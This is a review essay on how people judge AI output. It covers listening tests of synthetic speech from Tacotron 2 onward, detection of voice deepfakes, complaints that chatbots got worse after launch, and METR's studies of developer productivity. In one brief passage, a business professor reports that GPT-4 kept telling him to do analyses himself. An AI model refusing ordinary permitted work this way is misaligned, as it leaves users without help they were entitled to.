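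In December 2017, Google announced Tacotron 2, which combined a version of WaveNet with a second network that worked directly from text. Shen and Pang (2017) promised "human-like speech" in *Tacotron 2* but admitted that the system had trouble pronouncing words such as "decorum" and "merlot" and in extreme cases produced strange noises. Discover's *Is It a Human or Computer Talking?* said that nobody would mistake Siri or Alexa for a human, but that Google's new project could change that.

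| Opinion scores, out of 5 | Best older system | New system | Human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, US English | 3.86 | 4.21 | 4.55 |
| WaveNet, Mandarin | 3.79 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| Tacotron 2, US English | 4.34 | 4.53 | 4.58 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little in such tests. In the Mandarin test, listeners rated the human recordings slightly higher, at 4.25, after researchers reduced their audio quality.

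Shen and colleagues called Tacotron 2's speech "difficult to distinguish from real human speech", but they had not asked anyone to distinguish the two. Raters scored single clips and, separately, compared synthetic and human speech side by side. In the comparison, they narrowly preferred the human recordings, by 0.27 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and in their comments they mostly blamed mispronounced words.

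The main test also suited the system. The test sentences came from the same collection of recordings as the training material and shared some common words and patterns with it, which Shen and colleagues acknowledged could have raised the score. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15, while an earlier WaveNet system that it had clearly beaten in the main test scored 4.14. In another set of 100 sentences, the team found 23 with unnatural prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech).

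Novelty focus could have contributed to the high score, because WaveNet and Tacotron 2 had made the sound much cleaner and many of the remaining faults were in prosody. But people in 2017 could already hear that something was wrong when they had a human recording for comparison, so the score seems to be due at least as much to playing clips one at a time.

### The same system with different scores

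Scores from different listening tests can't be compared directly. The original Tacotron scored 3.82 in its own paper, *Tacotron* (March 2017), and 4.00 when the Tacotron 2 team tested it nine months later. Scores for human speech also vary. *WaveGlow* (2018), a paper on another speech generator, reports a score of 4.27 for recordings of a real speaker, which is lower than Tacotron 2's 4.53, but its listeners rated how pleasant the speech was, not how natural.

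Cooper and Yamagishi joked in their 2023 paper that Tacotron 2 appeared to have got worse over the years, from its original score of 4.53 to 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They added that these scores can't validly be compared, because the studies used different listeners, sentences and rating scales. The studies also differed in the recordings used for training, the settings, and the component that turns the system's output into sound. The falling scores are not a retest, since the later researchers didn't play Google's 2017 audio to new listeners.

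The fall is still suggestive, because range-equalizing bias would produce one as competing systems improved, but so would a poorer build of Tacotron 2. When Cooper and Yamagishi tested a large collection of voices together in 2021, a version of Tacotron 2 was among the five best synthetic voices and did not differ significantly from the top-rated one.

### Old voices among new ones

In that experiment, reported in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) retested the original audio from several years of research competitions, including the Blizzard Challenge, in which teams build synthetic voices from the same set of recordings. They added human speech and some newer neural voices from ESPnet, a free software toolkit. Each of 304 Japanese listeners rated one sample from each of the 187 sources.

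| Competition year or source | Score of best synthetic voice | Significantly different from human speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.63 | Yes |
| 2009 | 3.87 | Yes |
| 2010 | 4.27 | No |
| 2011 | 4.12 | Yes |
| 2013 | 4.01 | No |
| 2016 | 3.63 | No |
| ESPnet | 4.33 | No |

In 2021, listeners who also heard much newer systems still rated the best synthetic voice from 2010 about as highly as human speech. This counts against the idea that old synthetic voices always sound bad to people who have heard better ones.

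The result is weaker evidence that the voice equalled a person, because the test included many poor voices, which made differences between good ones hard to detect. The result also depends on the human speech used for comparison. The best voice of 2016 scored no higher than the best of 2008, but only the 2008 voice differed significantly from the human speech of its own year. Cooper and Yamagishi attributed the low 2016 score mainly to the recordings that teams had to use that year. They found that listeners preferred professional speakers and rated human readings of book sentences lower than those of news.

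In the retest, new listeners ranked the systems within each Blizzard year in nearly the same order as the original listeners had, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. But their scores typically differed from the original ones by between a third and three quarters of a point.

A larger shift appeared in a 2022 experiment by Sébastien Le Maguer, Simon King and Naomi Harte, which Cooper and Yamagishi summarise. The researchers had people rate three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern neural systems. The ratings of all three older systems fell by a full point. Their order did not change, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, apparently because the presence of better voices pushed the older ones' ratings closer together. The summary gives no score for human speech, so it doesn't show whether the older voices were also rated further below it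 than before.

Cooper and Yamagishi's 2023 experiment narrowed the 187 sources to the best 11 without adding any good voices. The best synthetic voice from 2011 lost 1.28 points, falling from 4.12 to about 2.84. Five of the other sources were human speech, although the instructions told listeners that every voice was computer-generated.

The 2011 voice's score may have fallen partly because the new listeners were native English speakers, while the original ones were Japanese. It is fairer to compare two of the new tests, in which English speakers gave each source the same number of ratings. The 2011 voice scored 0.89 below its original score in the test with 23 sources and 1.28 below it in the test with 11, so removing the 12 lower-ranked sources lowered its score by about 0.4 points. The bias should be strongest for this voice, because it was the lowest-ranked synthetic voice in both tests.

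The rise in significant differences among the top 11, from 2 to 25, also has more than one possible cause. The 187 sources form 17,391 possible pairs, and the usual statistical correction for that many comparisons requires far stronger evidence for each one. Whatever the cause, the large test was poor at distinguishing good voices from each other or from human speech.

### Preferred to a person, but not mistaken for one

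Asking listeners whether a voice is human avoids some of these problems. In *The State Of TTS* (text-to-speech), Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) had 135 Americans listen to clips one at a time and say whether each came from a person or a machine. The researchers told them to listen for signs such as a robotic sound, odd pauses or the wrong emotion.

One of the systems was StyleTTS2, a free program whose developers had reported that listeners preferred it to human recordings. Varadhan and colleagues tested it on the same widely used collection of recordings, which was also part of its training data. Listeners judged its speech to be human 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real recordings. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, so listeners who heard a real and a synthetic clip together should pick the real one about 64% of the time. The developers' result may still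 be right, since preferring a voice is different from mistaking it for a person's.

Varadhan and colleagues then used livelier recordings of professional actors speaking in a conversational style. Each system had to imitate two of the actors from a sample of their speech. Listeners also rated the clips for quality from 0 to 100.

| | Judged to be human | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71% | 85 |
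| Human actors | 71% | 75 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 70% | 80 |
| F5-TTS | 50% | 71 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 45% | 68 |
| XTTS | 42% | 77 |
| StyleTTS2 | 39% | 71 |
| VoiceCraft | 31% | 49 |

By this measure, two commercial products had matched human speech. The test covered only short clips in two voices and had a margin of error of about four points, but both products passed and all the free systems failed. Listeners rated XTTS slightly higher than the actors but judged it human far less often, which again shows how misleading a quality rating can be.

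To find out how people could tell that the free systems were synthetic, the researchers had 15 listeners mark the faults they heard. The listeners marked a digital-sounding voice in 36% of cases for the free systems, 9% for the commercial ones and 7% for the humans. They marked flat delivery in 21% of cases for the free systems, 5% for the commercial ones and 2% for the humans.

Other test designs make synthetic speech look worse than it is. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) examined a common format in which listeners hear several versions of a sentence, one of them labelled as the human reference, and rate each from 0 to 100. In Tamil, the best synthetic voice scored 71 and the human speaker 85. When other listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, they preferred the synthetic voice by 0.24 points on a scale from −3 to 3. In Hindi, the speaker scored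 17 points higher than the best synthetic voice, but listeners in the blind comparison preferred the speaker by only 0.10 points. Listeners who know which version is the reference seem to mark down anything that differs from it, even when the difference sounds natural.

### Growing doubt about real recordings

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online listening game to repeat a 2021 study. Players heard one clip at a time, decided whether it was real or fake, and then saw the answer. The 2021 study had 472 players and 13 speech systems, and the new one had 1,768 players and 138 systems. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, using the formulas for sensitivity and response bias.

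| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fakes called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Response bias (β; above 1 leans towards "fake") | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people had become more distrustful of speech in general, but no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech. Their numbers suggest that both had changed. If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% of them. They caught 71%, which suggests that the fakes had become harder to spot and that the extra suspicion hid most of the effect. Anyone who looked only at the share of fakes caught would think that synthetic speech had barely improved in five years.

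Listeners may not even have grown more suspicious, because at least some of the real recordings were also new and may have sounded less natural than the old ones. Some came from the collection on which Varadhan and colleagues' listeners had mistaken more than a fifth of the real clips for synthetic speech.

Players detected 75% of the fakes from systems of the same general type as Tacotron 2, but only 61% of those from commercial services. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells one of these services.) Combined with the rate for real recordings, these figures give a sensitivity of about 1.05 for the Tacotron-type systems and 0.65 for the commercial ones. Listeners in 2026 could therefore usually identify a Tacotron-type voice as fake, even though Tacotron 2, the most famous example, had scored within 0.06 points of a human speaker. However, the clips weren't Google's own from 2017,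 and the players had practice and feedback. Accuracy was 67% in a player's first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, though some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

A newer design isn't always harder to detect. Players also caught 77% of the fakes from a more recent family of systems that includes F5-TTS. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an earlier online experiment in which people listening to English and Mandarin speech caught about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

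People did much worse in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), where their average accuracy on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls was below chance. They took hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a real person, but current systems can imitate all three, and some of the human speakers evidently sounded artificial. People misread cues in a similar way when they found AI-generated faces more convincing than photographs. Sixteen clips are too few to show how well people detect scam calls in general.

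### Holding a conversation

All these tests used isolated clips. A conversation gives a listener more evidence of how natural a voice sounds, because the tone and timing of each reply, as well as its words, have to suit what the other person just said.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a Turing test on nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud, including the voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Chinese models. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. Listeners heard these recordings and conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was a person. The study had collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners by September 15, 2025.

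No system came close to passing. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of trials, but recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

The researchers had made the task easier for the machines. They told some systems to play a role, such as a friend back from a holiday, and not to reveal that they were AIs. They threw out conversations in which a system gave itself away. They also evened out the pauses between speakers, so a slow reply wouldn't expose a machine, and removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't imitate. People judged recordings, so they couldn't ask their own trick questions.

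When raters scored the conversations on 18 aspects of human speech, the machines came close to people on logic, memory and pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and emphasis, and they rarely produced fillers such as "um" or audible breaths. Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech programs read out scripted conversations, many adapted from real human dialogue. These fooled people more often than most of the nine systems did, so the sound of the systems' voices was not their only problem.

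A test of pronunciation or clarity would have missed most of these faults, and so would a single score for "naturalness". *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides naturalness into ten separate qualities, from stressing the right syllable to matching the emotion of the text.

Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues infer that such tests may become harder to pass as the public gains experience. That would fit the idea that early listeners have untrained ears, but, as with the similar findings for AI images, the more experienced people may differ in other ways. The comparison also uses overall accuracy, so if most of the conversations judged involved a machine, listeners who were readier to say "machine" would have scored higher without hearing anything the others missed.

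### Improvised speech in 2026

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) offers a reason why prosody has lagged behind sound quality. King, a professor at Edinburgh who has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, points out that a written sentence doesn't specify how to say it. A person might stress any of the three words in "I like apples". Older systems learned something like an average of the possibilities, which may be a way of speaking that no human would use. Newer ones pick one at random from the range they have learned, which can sound much more human but makes the system less predictable.

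King thinks synthetic speech is now natural enough to deceive listeners, and calls this a "step change" after decades of gradual progress. He also considers current systems less stable than older ones. He wrote this assessment in May 2025 and made only minor revisions up to November 2026, so newer experiments are a better guide to the latest voices.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real meetings. Listeners heard a genuine clip and a synthetic copy of it, then chose the one they thought was real. They chose the copy in 27% to 36% of rounds when it came from Qwen3-TTS, depending on how the researchers ran the system. They chose it in at most 9% of rounds for each of the other three systems.

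F5-TTS had fooled listeners half the time in Varadhan and colleagues' test with actors, but it fooled them only 1% of the time here. Presenting the clips in pairs explains part of the drop, since by the usual theory it would have lowered the rate to about 35%. The clues the listeners described explain much of the rest. The real clips had background voices, breathing, microphone noise, and speakers who sped up and slowed down, while the copies usually kept a steady pace. Some of those clues come from the room rather than the voice, and there were only three listeners, all from the same workplace. Still, a system that does well on clean, rehearsed speech can clearly fail on ordinary speech.

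Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues avoided most of the clues from the room in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026). They took 120 replies that actors had improvised while playing customer-service staff, and had six commercial systems speak the same words. They played everything through a simulated telephone line, which made the audio quality more alike but left the timing unchanged. Listeners heard the customer, then the actor's reply and a synthetic one in random order.

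Listeners chose the synthetic voice in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more like a real person, and all six systems did significantly worse than the actors. One of the six was a new model from ElevenLabs, whose voices had matched human actors in the 2025 test. The results probably differ because people in 2025 heard each clip alone, with nothing before it, whereas these listeners could compare two replies to a customer they had just heard. The systems also received only the words of the reply, so they might do better in a product that gave them information about the call.

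Automatic scoring gave the opposite result. Girard and colleagues ran the clips through three programs that predict how natural listeners will find a voice, and all three rated the actors below every synthetic system. For two of the programs, the higher a synthetic clip scored, the less likely people were to find it more human than another synthetic clip. Bamgbose and colleagues planted specific faults in synthetic speech and found that neither programs of this kind nor AI models acting as judges reliably caught the range of errors that trained linguists could hear. A developer who relied on such scores could claim that a voice was better than human even if no listener agreed.

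Girard and colleagues tested eight of the many voices offered by each of the six systems. The variation among one system's voices was about three quarters as large as the variation between systems, so a company that demonstrates its best voice may lead people to overrate the others.

A second group of listeners heard the same pairs but chose which agent they would rather talk to. They picked the synthetic voice in 36% of trials, nearly twice as often as the first group had found it more human. The most popular system, from Cartesia, won 49% of its comparisons, about as often as the actors did. By November 2026, listeners were as willing to hear a short telephone reply from the best commercial voice as from a person, though they still found the person more human.

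## First impressions of new chatbots and coding agents

People judge chatbots and coding agents mainly by using them, often for weeks. (A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision.) Weeks of use should produce better judgments than a glance at a picture or a ten-second clip, because flaws have time to appear. But everyday use is not a controlled test, because people rarely know how the same task would have gone without the AI, and the company may change the model without telling them.

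### Complaints that a model got worse

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a few months many users were saying it had become "dumber". VentureBeat quoted a paying subscriber who said it had gone "from being a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". The Hindu reported that OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied this on July 13 and said each new version was smarter than the one before. He suspected that heavier use was making people notice problems they had missed at first.

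Welinder was defending a product, but some outsiders agreed. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, thought people were probably noticing more of the flaws because the novelty had worn off.

If that is right, the first impressions were too favorable. Novelty focus could be the reason: early users may have attended to what GPT-4 could newly do. But small samples would produce much the same result. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake in one answer out of 50, someone who has asked ten questions has about an 80% chance of never having seen it, while someone who has asked 200 almost certainly has. Most early users would then overrate the model even if they had paid attention to every answer.

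Users have repeatedly complained that models seem to get worse after launch. In November 2023, Digital Trends reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had repeated some old analyses and found that GPT-4 now kept telling him to do the work himself. In 2026, the developer mayerwin wrote in *Arena AI Model ELO History* that users commonly find that a leading model "feels amazing at launch" but seems "a bit off" weeks later.

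Opinion does not always worsen, however. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified the sentiment of Reddit posts about AI models. Posts about OpenAI's models grew steadily more negative in the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o. The share of positive posts about Anthropic's Claude models rose from about 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025. Both companies changed their models during those periods, so these trends don't show how opinion of any single, unchanged model changed over time.

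### When the model really had changed

A few days after Welinder's denial, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one test, the researchers asked the models whether a number was prime. The table comes from a later version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, so guessing would score 50%.

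| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some enthusiasts took the study as proof of what they had noticed themselves. Although GPT-4 got worse at some tasks, it got better at questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 became much better at recognising primes.

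In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behavior (what a model does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it is able to do). The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June one called almost every number composite. Testing only primes had made this change in the model's usual answer look like a collapse in ability. They also objected to the coding test, which had penalised the newer GPT-4 for adding explanatory text around its code.

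Adding composite numbers addresses part of this criticism, since the March version still scored 84%. The two results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Most composites are easier to recognise, often from the last digit, and the March version could evidently do that. The table supports their broader point, though. GPT-4 lost 33 points when told to reason step by step but only 9 when asked just for an answer. Most of the fall therefore came from the June version not following the instruction to reason, which cut its average reply from 638 characters to 4.

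Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction is little comfort to a user whose prompt has stopped working. Someone who relied on GPT-4's step-by-step answers in March and complained in June had noticed a real change.

Users were also right in August and early September 2025, when many complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic then found three separate faults in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

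Anthropic said in notices quoted by Willison (2025) that one of these problems affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and more of them in the last week. Most answers in August were therefore probably as good as before, which made it easy to dismiss the complaints as imagination.

Deliberate updates can also go unannounced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The two tests gave opposite results on whether harmful or helpful behavior was more common in long conversations.

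### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

To find out whether users change too, researchers need people to judge a fixed model without knowing which one it is. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that collects such judgments, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same.

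For any given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether harder questions could explain the rise, although the check was limited because the records did not include the text of the prompts. Among prompts that an AI had labelled as easy, the share still rose by 1.3 points a month. The share also rose when they compared each voter only with that voter's own earlier votes.

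These results only partly fit Welinder's explanation. Individual voters became harsher with time, as he would predict. But people who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by about 1.25 points for each month later they joined. They couldn't have learned those models' flaws from earlier use of the site. They had probably used other chatbots by then, which could have raised their expectations or taught them which faults to look for, but the voting data can't distinguish between these two effects.

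Voters who had just seen an especially strong model were no harsher in their next vote, so if contrast with better systems was the cause, it worked slowly.

During 2024, voters who picked a winner between two models chose the stronger one about as often at the end of the year as at the beginning. Comparing an old model with another unchanged model is therefore a better way to tell whether it has declined than asking whether its answers still seem good.

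A drift of under two points a month is also too slow to explain why a model would seem brilliant at launch and disappointing a few weeks later. However, Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured time by calendar date rather than from each model's release, so their averages could hide a steeper drop in the first weeks. Nobody seems to have published blind ratings of a single unchanged model week by week after its release. The tracker that mayerwin built can't substitute for such ratings because it plots Arena ratings, which depend on results against other models.

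### Developers who believed they were faster

The clearest evidence that users overrate AI tools comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

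The researchers defined the effect of AI as

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, because slightly harder ones had by chance fallen into the AI group.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
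| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers took about 119 minutes with it but believed they had taken 80. With so few people, the true slowdown could have been as small as 2% or as large as 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts their belief that AI had made them faster.

The measured times were also self-reported, but the developers recorded them task by task, and other measures of time gave similar results. The estimate of −20% was a general impression they gave at the end. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but misjudged how much the AI helped.

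None of the developers did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to check their impression against. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A developer who noticed how fast the code appeared but gave less thought to the time spent checking it would get the wrong impression. That would be novelty focus, but Becker and colleagues did not establish what the developers based their estimates on. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have taken that to mean they were working faster.

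After many hours of use, the developers lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20%. People who use a chatbot more may notice its wrong answers, but they evidently still miss a drawback that they can see only by comparison.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to programming in general. The developers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and old and had strict quality standards, all of which left less room for AI to help.

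### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the result was unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

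Among the tasks that remained, AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks and developers were the ones AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this, estimating that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. So the developers could partly predict where AI would help.

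The follow-up means that the 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of current tools, but it did not overturn the earlier finding that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

Large self-reported gains still need checking. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for less important tasks that it does quickly, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

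A newer study design lets every participant use AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, but it measured the program's running time rather than anyone's impression of the model.

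### Why informal tests mislead in both directions

Most people judge a new model by looking at benchmark scores or trying it themselves, not by running experiments. Goedecke argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that neither method is reliable. Benchmarks tend to make new models look too good, because companies aim for high scores and real work involves far more context than a test question.

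Personal tests can overrate or underrate a model. Trick questions make some strong models look stupid, while simple word puzzles no longer separate good models from better ones. In Simon Willison's well-known test, the model draws a pelican riding a bicycle, but it is hard to say whether a model that puts the feet on the pedals is better than one that draws the spokes. A model's conversational style can also make it seem more or less intelligent than it is. Goedecke's preferred test is to give the model real problems while working on them oneself, which takes time and is wasted effort if the model is poor.

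One engineer, Goedecke, thinks people underrated GPT-5 at first. The general mood at its launch was very negative, but three months later Goedecke considered the model very strong at tasks that take many steps with tools, and preferred its coding version to the alternatives. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found a backlash after GPT-5's release and then a recovery, and linked the backlash to OpenAI forcing users to change models. Some people were attached to GPT-4o, so part of the early anger was about losing it and was weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

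### Underrating what has become familiar

Familiarity can also make people underrate a model. When a chatbot failed at most things, its mistakes were funny and nobody expected better. Once it can handle most of a day's work, users focus much of their attention on its remaining mistakes because someone has to find and fix them. These mistakes also seem more baffling when the same model has just done something harder. Heavy users may think more about failures even as failures become rarer, overlook how much has improved, and expect less improvement in future. The most expert users may be especially prone to this reversal of novelty focus.

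The Arena votes support part of this argument. By the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated, a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end. Anyone who measured progress by how often people were dissatisfied would have concluded that there had been none. (Harder questions may explain some of this, since these totals cover every prompt and every model.)

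Dwelling on flaws is sometimes reasonable. If a coding agent gets one task in 20 wrong without warning, someone still has to check all 20, so a person deciding whether to leave it unsupervised is right to care more about that one failure than about the 19 successes. But it would be a mistake to treat the failure as evidence that the model has barely improved. Whether heavy users expect too little of future models is a separate question that only scoring past forecasts can settle.

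Goedecke gives another reason why progress may seem to stop. A weak chess player would lose to both an early-1980s computer program and a modern one, and couldn't tell from the defeats that the modern one is far stronger. Similarly, people can easily see a model improve at a task until it matches them, but have trouble seeing any improvement after that. Side-by-side comparison wouldn't help a judge who can't follow either answer. This doesn't show that models are still improving, but it does mean that a feeling of stagnation is weak evidence that they aren't. In programming, people can avoid this problem by measuring a result such as running time.

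AI researchers have long complained that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern often called the AI effect. Chess was a standard example of a task that needed intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many people then dismissed the program's play as mere calculation. Sometimes this is a fair correction, because a program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else shows that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But people who change the test each time a machine passes it will always conclude that machines have made no progress towards intelligence, however many tasks they learn to do.

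## Competing explanations, tested against the cases

Five things could each make a new system's output seem closer to human work than it is: observers attend to what is new, they contrast it with older systems, they haven't learned to see or hear its flaws, their tests are outdated, and publicity influences them. Several of these could operate at once. To tell them apart, we need results that one explanation predicts and the others don't.

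### Attention to what has changed

Novelty focus resembles the focusing illusion, in which someone who judges a whole thing while attending to one part gives that part too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman named the illusion in 1998 in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* They asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to 5. Some students rated their own lives, while others guessed how a similar student at another university would feel.

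Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate than Midwesterners, but no more satisfied with life overall. Yet students in both regions expected a Californian to be about 0.6 points more satisfied with life. This expected advantage came mainly from obvious differences between the regions, such as the weather. The students were right that California's climate was more pleasant, but they overestimated how much that mattered. Similarly, a listener may be right that a new synthetic voice sounds much cleaner, but overestimate how close that brings it to human speech.

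Schkade and Kahneman add that people normally judge changes rather than lasting states, so experience should weaken the illusion. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% for a bad mood and 53% for a good one.

If novelty focus explains an overrating, asking raters about the neglected aspect should lower their overall verdict, though the question probably has to be specific. In an earlier study that Schkade and Kahneman cite, the correlation between students' reported happiness and the number of dates they had been on that month was 0.12, but it rose to 0.66 when the researchers asked about dates first. But telling students that the California survey was about climate had no effect.

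The students in Schkade and Kahneman's study had to imagine another person's life, whereas a listener in a speech test has just heard the clip. Novelty focus may therefore affect people who remember or read about a demonstration more than people who rate the output itself.

*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, an essay by a software developer, applies a similar idea to AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, at the yearly film show at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, the developer would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in flickering torchlight. A year later, after seeing a new method for simulating hair, the developer would laugh at how cartoonish the adventurer's hair had been. The essay suggests that each new AI model impresses people so much that they can't see what it lacks until a better one arrives. This describes novelty focus well, but the memory also fits other explanations,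 because the old hair looked bad only after the developer had seen better hair.

### Contrast with recent examples

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against an adaptation level, which is roughly the average of their past experience. Pollock's *Theories of Contextual Judgement* expresses this judgment as a function that rises with an item's quality and falls as the average of earlier items rises. A voice that once sounded better than average will therefore sound worse after the average has improved.

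Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory also takes account of how the other items are spread out. As Pollock explains, raters try to divide the range of quality evenly among the categories on the scale, but they also try to use each category about equally often. Parducci's formula combines the two:

judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank position

Both positions run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w is the weight raters give to the range. Suppose w is 0.5 and a voice has a quality of 80 out of 100. Multiplying the judgment by 4 and adding 1 converts it to the usual scale from 1 to 5.

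| | Beside voices of 20, 40, 60 and 100 | Beside voices of 70, 90, 95 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the range | (80 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.75 | (80 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 0.33 |
| Rank position | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Judgment | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Score out of 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Human speech, if it is the voice with a quality of 100, scores 5.0 in both tests. The synthetic voice scores 1.0 point lower in one test and 2.8 points lower in the other, although neither recording has changed.

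The formula never changes the order of the voices, because a better voice always has a higher position on both measures. Contrast should therefore raise or lower the scores of old systems, and widen or narrow the gaps between them, without changing their ranking. Novelty focus could change the ranking. If listeners used to care mostly about buzzing and now care mostly about stress, a buzzing voice with good stress could overtake a clean one with bad stress.

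Contrast can make a real difference between a machine and a person look smaller, but it can lead to a claim of human parity only if the test is also too small or noisy to detect that difference.

### Learning to notice new faults

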